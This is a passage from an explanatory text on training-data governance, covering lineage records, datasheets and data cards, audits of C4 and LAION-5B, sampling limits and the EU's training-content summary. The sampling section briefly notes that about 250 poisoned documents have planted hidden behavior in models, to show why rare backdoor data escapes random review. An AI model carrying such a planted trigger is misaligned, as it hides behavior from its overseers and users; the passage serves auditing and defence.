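Developers measure these amounts in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Suppose extraction yields 1,000 billion tokens, filtering removes 600 billion and deduplication removes another 250 billion, leaving 150 billion tokens of web text. The developer adds 30 billion tokens of code and 10 billion of books, and trains on the web text once, the code twice and the books four times. The training program should therefore process 150 + 60 + 40 = 250 billion tokens. If its log shows 240 billion, someone has to explain the difference, which could be one missing pass over the books. The developer should reconcile each source separately, because a source loaded twice by mistake can hide, in the total, another that failed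 to load, much as the undrawn promise nearly hid the New York loan.

The same example shows why the last two steps belong in any account of training data composition. Books make up about 5% of the stored files but 16% of the tokens the model processes. A reviewer with only an inventory of the files would underestimate the share of books in training by a factor of about three.

Filtering and deduplication need more detailed records than a bank would keep. Some filters are learned models that score pages for quality. A developer needs the exact model to repeat the filtering, and also needs the examples of good and bad pages the model learned from to explain it. If 50 sites carry the same article and deduplication keeps one copy, the record should list all 50 addresses. Otherwise the developer may credit a site that copied the article and lose the terms set by the original publisher.

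Version control and adaptability are both easy to apply to training data. For version control, the developer keeps each version of the corpus and records which model used it. For adaptability, the developer can search an index of the final text to answer questions nobody anticipated, such as whether the corpus contains a bank's 1,000 test complaints.

Accuracy and completeness apply only partly to training data. A bank can check a recorded balance against the signed contract. A developer can likewise check stored text against the original web page, but a faithful copy of false medical advice will pass that test. A bank's loan total is complete when it includes every loan the bank has made, but developers have no list of the pages that a general-purpose corpus ought to contain.

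### Audits of dataset records

The records for public datasets fall well short of this standard. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, has audited them several times. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning, back to their creators and compared the licences they found with those on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate was above 50%. The group reduced the share with no known licence to about 30% by checking papers and original repositories. Much of the missing information therefore existed but was lost as people copied and repackaged the data, a loss that lineage is meant to prevent.

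Longpre and colleagues later extended the audit to speech and video in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), which covers nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. A company that checked only the licence on the finished dataset, and not the terms of its sources, would usually see no problem.

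Permissions also change over time. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training corpora, checking each site's robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages they may visit. Within about a year, new restrictions closed off roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web corpus, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A lineage record without download dates could not show whether a site allowed the visit when the text was collected.

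These audits are good evidence about legal risk and how far a reviewer can trust a dataset's label, but weak evidence about a model's behavior. A model learns the same thing from a text whether its listed licence is right, wrong or missing.

### A risk total is a sum, but a model is not

Lineage explains the shipping company's €75 million because the figure is a sum. Write eᵢ for the exposure on item i:

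T = Σ eᵢ

If the bank removes one loan, T falls by the amount of that loan, whatever else is in the total. A reviewer who has checked every item and the addition can fully explain T.

A model's behavior can't be divided among its training documents in this way, because each document's effect depends on the others. Suppose we measure a document's effect by how much removing it from the training data lowers the model's chance of correctly giving the date of a certain treaty. If 1,000 pages give the date, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, so their separate effects add up to nearly zero. Yet removing all 1,000 could leave the model unable to answer. If only one page gives the date, removing it may matter a great deal. That page's lineage record would be the same whether it was the only source or one of 1,000. Researchers can use data attribution to estimate the influence of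 particular examples, but they need the trained model or repeated training runs as well as the lineage record.

Banks meet the same limit in their own risk models. For the earlier portfolio of 1,000 loans, perfect lineage would confirm the amounts and the borrowers but would not reduce uncertainty about the correlation between defaults. The Basel Committee therefore classes model results as approximations and says banks should set separate expectations for their reliability. BCBS 239 was not meant to replace the review of a model's assumptions, even for models far simpler than a neural network.

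A well-documented processing step can have an unexpected effect. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), by Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, describes building an open corpus of web text called FineWeb. The team first deduplicated about 90 crawl snapshots against one another, which removed more than 90% of the text in a snapshot from 2013. They then trained small models on what was left of that snapshot and on the discarded text after deduplicating it on its own. The discarded text produced the better model, so they switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately. A lineage record would have been equally accurate for either method, and the team found out which was better by training and testing models.

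Lineage is more useful once someone has noticed a fault. If a model keeps repeating an obsolete rule on mortgage deposits, the developer can search the corpus for the wording, find that most of the matches come from one abandoned website, and list everything else from that site. The site may not be the cause, since the model might have learned the rule elsewhere. To confirm it, the developer would have to train again without the site and see whether the error goes away. A bank can correct the shipping company's name and rerun its total the same day, but a developer who corrects the corpus still has a model that repeats the old rule until further training changes it.

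## Datasheets and data cards: what dataset documentation records

Dataset documentation is a written account of a dataset's contents and limits, why it was collected, whom it describes and what its labels were supposed to mean. A reviewer can learn little about the last three from a lineage record, which begins with the source files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations register no training dataset without this documentation, so that the next user doesn't have to infer past decisions from the lineage. Documentation is the part of the data record most like a list of assumptions, because the dataset's creators have to state their choices in writing.

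### The datasheet

The best-known format comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component. A capacitor's datasheet gives its operating temperatures and plots how much charge-storing capacity it loses over 1,000 hours, so an engineer can tell whether it suits a circuit. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a similar document.

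Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for two audiences. Dataset creators would reflect on how they make, distribute and maintain a dataset, including "any underlying assumptions". Users would learn enough to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. Over about two years, Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies and had lawyers review them. They reworded questions that invited a yes or no, and replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. The final version, published in 2021, has 50 questions in seven groups, not counting spaces for comments.

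| Group | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Purpose, creators, funders |
| Composition | 15 | What each record represents, sampling, errors, sensitive content |
| Collection process | 11 | Methods, dates, workers' pay, notice and consent |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | 3 | Changes to the raw data, and whether the creators kept the original |
| Uses | 5 | Past uses, possible uses, uses to avoid |
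| Distribution | 6 | Recipients, licences, legal restrictions |
| Maintenance | 7 | Contact person, corrections, updates, old versions |

Creators should read the composition and collection questions before gathering any data, while they can still change their plans.

A bank's model reviewer would recognize some of the questions, such as whether the sample is "representative of the larger set" and how the creators checked. An honest answer for the lender's 20,000 loans would mention that the rejected applicants are missing.

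Another question is whether the dates of collection match "the creation timeframe of the data associated with the instances". If a developer downloads ten-year-old news articles today, the answer is no, and a user should expect the facts in them to be ten years out of date. A third question is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" The answer could prevent unsuitable uses, as the written limit did when it kept a scorecard built on salaried borrowers from being applied to the self-employed.

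### Data statements and Data Cards

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a similar document for language data in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). They ask which variety of a language the dataset contains, who the speakers were and who labeled the examples. An "English" dataset might consist of posts by young Americans, labeled by workers in another country who miss some of the slang. A developer who uses the data for other English speakers assumes that the difference doesn't matter. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding these questions to the datasheet of any text dataset.

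Google's data cards are for readers who may never open the data, such as lawyers, product managers and internal reviewers. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a structured summary covering 31 themes, which they developed while helping 12 teams write 22 cards. Each theme has questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, the questions are first whether the dataset contains any, then whether the team collected them on purpose, and finally why the team included them and how that might affect the dataset's use.

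Teams found the most detailed questions the hardest, because they had to explain things they knew but had never put into words. The answers to those questions were also the ones that helped people assess risks. A program can fill in counts and other statistics more accurately than a person, but readers objected to automating answers that contained assumptions or reasons. Gebru and colleagues also oppose automation, because it would let creators skip the reflection that a datasheet is meant to prompt. Other researchers are pursuing it. *MetaGAI* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for systems that write model and data cards. Such a system can summarize what a team has published but can't supply reasons that nobody wrote down.

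### What a datasheet revealed about BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books, mostly fiction. Google used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and OpenAI used it for early GPT models. Its creators introduced it with a short paragraph and six statistics. They said it contained 11,038 free books by "yet unpublished authors", each longer than 20,000 words, in 16 genres, and gave the number of books in a few of those genres.

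More than five years after BookCorpus was released, Bandy and Vincent (2021) answered the datasheet questions for it in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. They found only 7,185 different books. The creators had sorted the files into genre folders, and 2,930 books were in more than one folder, so over a third of the files were repeats. A developer who trained on all the files would unintentionally give a book listed under three genres triple weight. The dataset was also supposed to exclude books shorter than 20,000 words, but 98 files were empty and 655 had fewer than 20,000 words.

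The authors had put their books on Smashwords, an ebook site, so they were not really unpublished. They had not agreed to this use, and many had tried to rule out copying. A notice that readers who had not bought the book should buy their own copy occurs 788 times. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021, although some of that gap may reflect changes on the site in the meantime.

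A reviewer with only the first description would have had the wrong number of books and would not have known about the unintended weighting or the legal problem. Bandy and Vincent discovered most of this by opening the files and counting, using the questions about errors, redundancies and consent to decide what to look for. They could not be certain that their copy was the one used to train BERT, but its word count exactly matched the published figure.

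The datasheet is much less informative about the models. Bandy and Vincent warn that a model trained on many explicit romance novels could produce pornographic or sexist text in unrelated settings. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Predicting a model's bias from the subjects of its training books is uncertain, as the example of religion shows. Earlier measurements suggested that some models trained on BookCorpus favored Christianity. That seems to fit Smashwords, which lists 2,671 books about Christianity and 1,305 about Islam. But in BookCorpusOpen, a later re-creation of the dataset, books about Islam outnumber those about Christianity by 229 to 154. BookCorpus itself has no subject labels, so a reviewer could have used either collection as a guide, and the two would have led to opposite predictions. Counting books about a religion is also a poor way to judge what their writers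 think of it.

### How completely people fill in dataset cards

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models and datasets, gives creators a template for a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. The table shows how many of the other 7,433 cards had each section of the template filled in, with counts calculated from the percentages and rounded.

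| Section | Contents | Share filled in | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Summary, tasks, languages | 46% | 3,400 |
| Dataset structure | Fields, examples, splits | 34% | 2,500 |
| Dataset creation | Reasons, sources, labeling | 15% | 1,100 |
| Considerations for using the data | Social impact, biases, limitations | 8% | 600 |
| Additional information | Creators, licence, citation | 58% | 4,300 |

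The sections on creation and considerations would be the most useful to a reviewer of assumptions, but they are the emptiest. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with all five sections, compared with 7.9% of datasets nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, the considerations section made up only 2.1% of the text, so counting completed sections overstates how informative the cards are.

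In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets on four sites against a list based largely on the datasheet questions. The documentation listed past uses for 95% of the datasets and recommended uses for 62%. It described how the data were collected for only 53%, explained sampling, cleaning or labeling for 39%, and gave collection dates for 19%. Only two datasets had advice on uses to avoid. The researchers looked only at each dataset's download page, so some of the missing information may exist in papers.

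The design of the site made a large difference. Every dataset on OpenML and the UCI repository, which build licence terms into their standard description, had them, compared with only 48% on Hugging Face. A host can therefore get a field filled in by requiring it, but can't ensure that the answer is thoughtful.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found card files for 71% of about a million Hugging Face datasets this September, up from 58% in 2023, but did not check whether the files had meaningful content. *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026) examined the content of cards for 11,682 datasets with at least 500 downloads. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, it found that 3.5% described their source data and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations. *The Operationalization Gap* (Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von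 Saß and colleagues, 2026) audited 29,000 descriptions on Hugging Face and the research archive Zenodo, and found that complete provenance was extremely rare, even for Hugging Face datasets linked to model training.

A reviewer who starts from a model may not know which data cards to read. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models have their training datasets listed in the site's metadata.

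### Whether documentation changes decisions

The clearest examples of documentation's effects involve the people who write it. One Google team had images in which annotators had drawn boxes around people and labeled each person's apparent age and gender. While the team was preparing its Data Card, internal reviewers could not tell whether it was acceptable that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The team traced this to the size of the boxes, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the image, and added an explanation to the card.

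A second team was building a set of biographies for translation research. Its card took about 20 hours to write and led the team to rethink parts of the dataset's design, which delayed the project. Discussions about the card also led to an agreed definition of gender for the labels. Pushkarna and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and anecdotal. They designed the cards themselves and had no comparison group of teams working without one.

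*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites evaluations in which people found information faster and did better work with cards than with ordinary prose. Those cards described AI systems, not datasets, and someone who finds a fact about a dataset faster may still choose an unsuitable dataset.

A card can also give false reassurance. Some Google teams copied a finished card from a similar dataset, including answers that were wrong for their own data, and some wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites TukaBench, whose paper describes 986 test items in Hausa, a West African language, but whose public release contains 300. A developer who checked only that the citation worked and the dataset page existed would miss the difference.

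### Choices that nobody can recover from the data

Some choices can't be seen in a dataset's files, so each later user has to guess what the creators meant unless they recorded it. This is the best argument for treating documentation as a statement of assumptions. In the biographies, the labels "masculine" and "feminine" depend on gendered words in the text, but a user who had only the files might think the labels recorded how each person identifies. In the image dataset, a user might treat "unknown" ages as random gaps and delete those people, which would mostly remove people who appear small in the picture. In a loan file, a column headed "default" might mean that a loan was 90 days late or that it was written off.

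Once written down, these choices can serve many of the same purposes as a model's stated assumptions. Creators can commit to them before anyone trains a model. A reviewer can test many of them separately, by counting distinct books or having a second person relabel a sample. A list of unsuitable uses can limit where a dataset is used, just as an assumption limits where a scorecard is used. Documentation is least useful for predicting how a model will fail.

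### What the datasheet questions leave out

None of the 50 questions is about what a model trained on the data will do. The closest is whether anything about the data's composition or collection might affect future uses, for example by leading to unfair treatment of a group. The answer depends on what the dataset's creators foresee. The Data Card template includes the performance of models already trained on the dataset, which is useful, but a new model may have a different architecture and also learn from other data.

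A manufacturer can measure a capacitor's behavior and print the results in a datasheet, but a dataset has no behavior to measure until someone trains a model on it. In their 2018 draft, Gebru and colleagues said that a datasheet for a pretrained model would cover the model's "tested behavior" as well as its training data. Google researchers later proposed a separate document, the model card, to describe the model.

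Creators can also report only what they intended or noticed. The Pile is a collection of about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, made for training language models. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) say in *Datasheet for the Pile* that checking every text is impractical and that some of their answers are uncertain, and they invite corrections. They do make some predictions about models, such as that including computer code could help researchers who can't program to produce it. But these predictions concern abilities they hoped for, and a validator mainly needs to know about failures.

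Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets have limits, because creators cannot anticipate every use of a dataset and often lack the demographic labels needed to detect bias, sometimes for privacy reasons. Datasheets are also awkward for datasets that change often, and writing them takes time that organizations may not reward.

Defenders can fairly reply that documentation was designed for accountability and informed choice, not for predicting a model's behavior. It is meant to answer questions such as who made a dataset, who paid for it and whether the people in it consented. By that standard, its main problem is incomplete answers, since Rondina and colleagues found the funder for only 6% of datasets and a contact for the owner for 30%. This defense doesn't help a validator who wants to use a datasheet in place of a review of the model's assumptions. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues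 argued that without information about the data, even experts could not say with any certainty when a model might fail badly, but they did not argue that having the information would be enough.

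## C4 and LAION-5B: trying to review a corpus taken from the web

Filling in a datasheet requires knowing what is in the dataset. Nobody has read a whole corpus taken from the web, so its creators can describe how they built it but not much of what it contains. Researchers have tried to learn more by auditing public corpora after their release, especially C4, a collection of English web text, and LAION-5B, a collection of image links with captions.

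### What auditors found in C4

Google researchers made C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the web. They dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing any word from a public list of "bad" words. This left 365 million documents with 156 billion tokens, which Google used to train the influential model T5. Google published the filtering scripts but not the filtered text, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars.

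Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, put the text online and examined it. The largest single source was Google's patent site. Another 34 million tokens came from US military sites. Servers in the United States hosted 51% of a sample of pages, about 30 times as many as servers in India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population. (Server location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives.)

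Software produced some of the text. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so most of their English versions were probably machine-translated. Some of the older patents had been converted from paper by scanning software, which introduced misspellings and dropped words.

C4 also contained text from tests used to evaluate models. In one test, a model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of those sentences word for word, but only 1.8% of the questions. For tests of summarizing and similar tasks, it contained between 2% and 25% of the reference answers. A model trained on C4 could get some test answers right from memory.

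The word list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because those documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

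The list also removed some people's writing far more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues estimated that it cut 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These estimates are rough because they come from a model that learned dialects from tweets, not web pages, but the gap is very large. A reviewer who knew only that C4 had a filter for offensive language would have expected less pornography but had no reason to expect this disparity between dialects.

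Dodge and colleagues also compared the corpus with a model's behavior. They asked a descendant of T5 to answer 294,000 questions that forced it to choose between two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model favored Jewish people and disfavored Arab people more than almost any other group. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". These counts match the model's bias, but the researchers tested the model first and then counted words for the two groups that stood out. They did not show that the text caused the bias. Someone starting from the corpus would have had to choose which of thousands of such differences to worry about.

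They acknowledged that they had checked for only some of the possible problems, and left personal information for others to examine. Two years later, in *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers.

### How a researcher found abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B in 2022. Each of its 5.85 billion entries has a link to an image, a caption and a few automatic scores, including one for how likely the image is to be pornographic. The creators published a datasheet and advised against using the dataset in products without careful checks. Developers nevertheless trained Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, on parts of it. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, LAION's leaders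 had acknowledged in public chats as early as 2021 that their datasets might include child abuse images.

LAION-5B had been public for well over a year when the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online harms, began to check it in September 2023. The observatory's chief technologist published the results that December (Thiel, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023) and described the search to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. An outside party had sent a sample of suspicious links, but none matched a known abuse image. Thiel's team then took the images that LAION's own scores rated most likely to be pornographic and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. For each match, the team searched the dataset for similar images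 and sent those too. A separate classifier picked out possible new cases, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked them so that the researchers never had to view the images.

The team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that it was two to five times what the team had found. LAION withdrew the dataset the day before the report came out.

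In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset. It had checked the dataset against Thiel's list and 16.2 million fingerprints from child protection organizations, and removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and rejects higher estimates, but the figure covers only images that someone had already identified, since a new image would not match anything on the lists. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that combined a very high pornography score with suspicious keywords, and concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough to keep such material out.

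The report was cautious about how these images had affected the models. An image generator can learn about children from ordinary photographs and about sex from legal pornography, and then combine the two. Deleting every illegal image is necessary, for the victims and under the law, but a model trained on what remains might still produce abuse images. A reviewer who judged each image separately would miss this danger.

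An audit can still change a decision. Google trained its image generator Imagen partly on a LAION dataset, and kept it from the public in 2022 after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data, according to Fortune (2023).

### The arithmetic of reading and sampling

A large language model may learn from 15 trillion tokens, which is 11.25 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. A person reading 250 words a minute without pause would need about 86,000 years to read them, and a thousand people working 2,000 hours a year would need 375 years. C4 is much smaller, but one person reading without pause would still need nearly 900 years.

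A reviewer can read a random sample instead, which works well for common features. Suppose 5% of a corpus is advertising. In a sample of 10,000 documents, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95/10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 4.5% and 5.5%. The same sample is almost as informative about a billion documents as about a million. A sample can also expose a fault that affects a whole source. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that reading samples of a Tamil language model's data revealed one source in which placeholders had replaced all the numbers and English words.

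Rare items are much harder to find. If a fraction p of the documents has some feature, the chance that n random documents all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The table applies this to a corpus of 3 billion documents, at two minutes per document and 2,000 hours per working year.

| Frequency | Number in the corpus | Sample needed | Reading time |
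|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 150 million | 60 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,000 | 3 million | 50 working years |
| 1 in 12 million | 250 | 36 million | 600 working years |

The last row matters because experimenters have planted hidden behavior in models with about 250 poisoned documents.

A sample can estimate averages well and still miss rare items, because the precision of an estimate depends on how many examples the sample contains. The relative error is roughly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of examples. In 10,000 documents, the reviewer finds about 500 advertisements and can estimate their share to within a few percent of its value. The same sample contains an expected 0.01 examples of a one-in-a-million feature, so the reviewer will almost certainly find none, and the averages will look the same whether the corpus has 3,000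 such documents or zero. If the reviewer reads 10,000 documents and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 900,000 documents in this corpus.

In LAION-5B, about one entry in 5.8 million was a confirmed abuse image. A reviewer sampling at random would have had to check about 17 million images for a 95% chance of finding one, and a sample of 100,000 would have had a 98% chance of containing none. Thiel's team found them because it knew what it was looking for and could use LAION's pornography scores to decide where to look.

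The reviewer also has to choose between sampling documents and sampling tokens. The word list used to filter C4 removed 8% of documents and 21% of tokens. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a census of formatting in pretraining corpora, concludes that such statistics depend as much on the sampling rule as on the corpus, and recommends stating the rule on the dataset's card.

### What automated review finds and misses

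A program can check every document, which avoids the sampling problem for anything it can recognize. But in a corpus this large, even a small error rate produces many errors. Suppose 3,000 of 3 billion documents contain dangerous instructions, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will find 2,970 of the dangerous documents, miss 30, and flag about 3 million harmless ones. One person would need 50 working years to read the flagged documents, and only about one in a thousand would be dangerous. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more dangerous documents.

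Error rates also vary between corpora. Elazar and colleagues wrote a program to find phone numbers and checked 100 random matches by hand in each corpus. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models, 94 of the 100 were real phone numbers. In the English part of LAION-5B, only 7 were. The check didn't measure how many phone numbers the program missed. The team also looked for toxic language, using both a classifier and a list of terms. In at least one corpus, the classifier flagged about 100 times as many documents as the list.

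Deduplication saves some reading. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama and in the English part of LAION-5B were exact duplicates. Removing half of a 15-trillion-token corpus would still leave 43,000 years of reading. C4 has no exact duplicates, but it has large groups of pages produced from one template, such as those on a phone directory site that differ only in the number. The team found them by plotting document lengths and looking for unexpected spikes, one of the few ways to discover a problem without specifying it in advance.

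Search works well for answering specific questions. Elazar and colleagues' software can count and search for phrases across ten corpora totaling 35 terabytes. They used it to look for 82 sets of test questions in four of them. They found little or nothing from 67 of the sets, but RedPajama contained one complete set. But a search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase. Search is also less helpful to someone who has no question yet. Elazar and colleagues write that even if OpenAI or Google shared their training data, it would be "unclear where to start".

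One way to find a question to ask about the training data is to start from something the model has written. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research lab. Its index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps those with the least common wording, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. For one model, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

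An OLMoTrace match shows that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching document as the cause of the model's answer or as evidence that the answer is true. In an early test, a human expert gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. The tool can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code and found that renaming variables broke the longer matches, so the true source no longer came first. Because OLMoTrace needs an answer to trace, it can help explain a fault someone has noticed, but a reviewer can't use it to predict faults before the model exists.

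### The best present case: fully open corpora

Most of these tools need access to the training data, and a few developers now provide it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a family of Ai2 models released with everything used to make them, including 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text, the mix of about 6 trillion tokens chosen from it for pretraining, the programs that filtered and deduplicated the text, and copies of the models saved during training. An outsider can therefore check much of what a lineage record should contain. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* models, updated in October 2026, also come with documented training data, and their developers took steps to remove personal information and respect websites' opt-outs.

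The newest release is Olmicro, a set of five small models that Ai2 published on 30 November 2026. The largest was pretrained on about 5 trillion tokens. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says the release includes the data and 1,707 saved copies from different points in training. A researcher who suspects a source can resume training from one of these copies with different data and compare the results, which gives much stronger evidence than reading the source does.

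In a post the same day, Ai2 said that outsiders had used its open releases to find unintended behavior, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. This is good evidence that access to data helps people find problems, but the findings were about model behavior, and the researchers could study the trained models as well as the data.

A corpus can also be open without anyone having reviewed it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a "fully auditable training run" on about 450 billion tokens, which would take one person about 2,600 years to read. Its developers combined four public sources and relied mostly on the filters the sources' creators had already applied. They did not remove near-duplicates between the two web corpora. To review this model's data, an auditor would also have to review those earlier filters, including the classifiers used to select pages for quality.

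### Which obstacles better tools remove

Better tools help most with the problem of size, because a language model can now do much of the reading. If a small model costs ten cents per million tokens, it could read Olmo 3's pretraining mix for about $600,000. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of training their largest model at about $2.75 million, so a full automated reading would be expensive but possible. The small model would still make mistakes, and someone would have to tell it what to report.

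No tool can supply a complete list of what to report. Web text has no fixed set of inputs, as a scorecard does, so auditors have to think of each thing to check. They have checked for patents, test questions, dialects, slurs and phone numbers. Tools that detect anomalies, such as the spikes in document length, can add to the list, but a harmful pattern may not look unusual. A fault in the finished model can also show auditors where to look, but by then they are explaining the result of a test on the model.

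The word list removed medical pages because it ignored the rest of the page. A language model that reads whole pages would avoid most of those errors, but some of the context is not on the page. Dodge and colleagues point out that whether a slur is offensive can depend on who uses it, and a web page often doesn't identify its author. The effect of a document can also depend on the rest of the corpus, as with the separate images of children and of adult sex.

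Better software doesn't help reviewers examine a corpus that its developer hasn't disclosed. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable downloadable models and found that none came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers disclose the size of a corpus, but as *What Carries Forward?* (2026) points out, size doesn't show where the text came from or how much there is of each kind. The European Union now requires a public summary of training content, which provides far less information than access to the data would.

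Synthetic text, written by other models, is a growing obstacle. Agaram's training data include about 1.35 billion tokens of Tamil in Roman letters, of which people wrote only about 20 million. The rest came from machine translation and from conversations written by another model. Detectors can't reliably identify such text on the web, though a developer who generates it can record which model wrote it and from what instructions. Even that record may not be enough for a reviewer. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose training data include machine-translated and synthetic German. By a strict standard of openness, its developers count only one part of the data as closed, a commercially licensed corpus that supplied 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of training. The synthetic text counts as open because anyone may download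 and share it. But its errors and slant come partly from the model that wrote it, so a reviewer would also need to know what that model learned from, which its developer may never have disclosed.

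## The European Union's required summary of training content

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so they depend on what developers publish. Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum by requiring anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even an open-source one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and preference training, and every source, copyrighted or not.

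The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) begins with copyright holders, who need to know what a developer used before they can object. The Commission also wanted to help people whose personal data ended up in training and to support fair competition between companies. Two other aims are closer to model validation: helping companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are, and helping researchers study its limitations. But the Commission did not design the summary to let readers predict what a model will do.

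### What a provider has to fill in

The Commission published the form in July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The form has sections on the model in general, its data sources, and some aspects of data processing. The Act calls the company responsible for a model its "provider".

| Part of the form | What the provider must give | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Types of content, a size band for text, images, audio and video, languages, date of the newest data | Exact size |
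| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest | Each dataset's share of training |
| Licensed data | Whether there are any, and in which media | Who licensed them and what they contain |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if already publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Crawled data | Crawlers' names and behavior, dates, types of site, main domains | Individual pages, amount from each domain |
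| User data | Whether the provider trained on them, and from which products | Amount, and how the provider chose them |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated them | Amount, and the instructions to those models |
| Other sources, such as human labels | A description in prose | The instructions to the labelers |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Other filters |

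The size bands are wide. For text, a provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, so it would include both the small corpus of 190 billion tokens in the lineage example and Olmo 3's pretraining mix of about 6 trillion.

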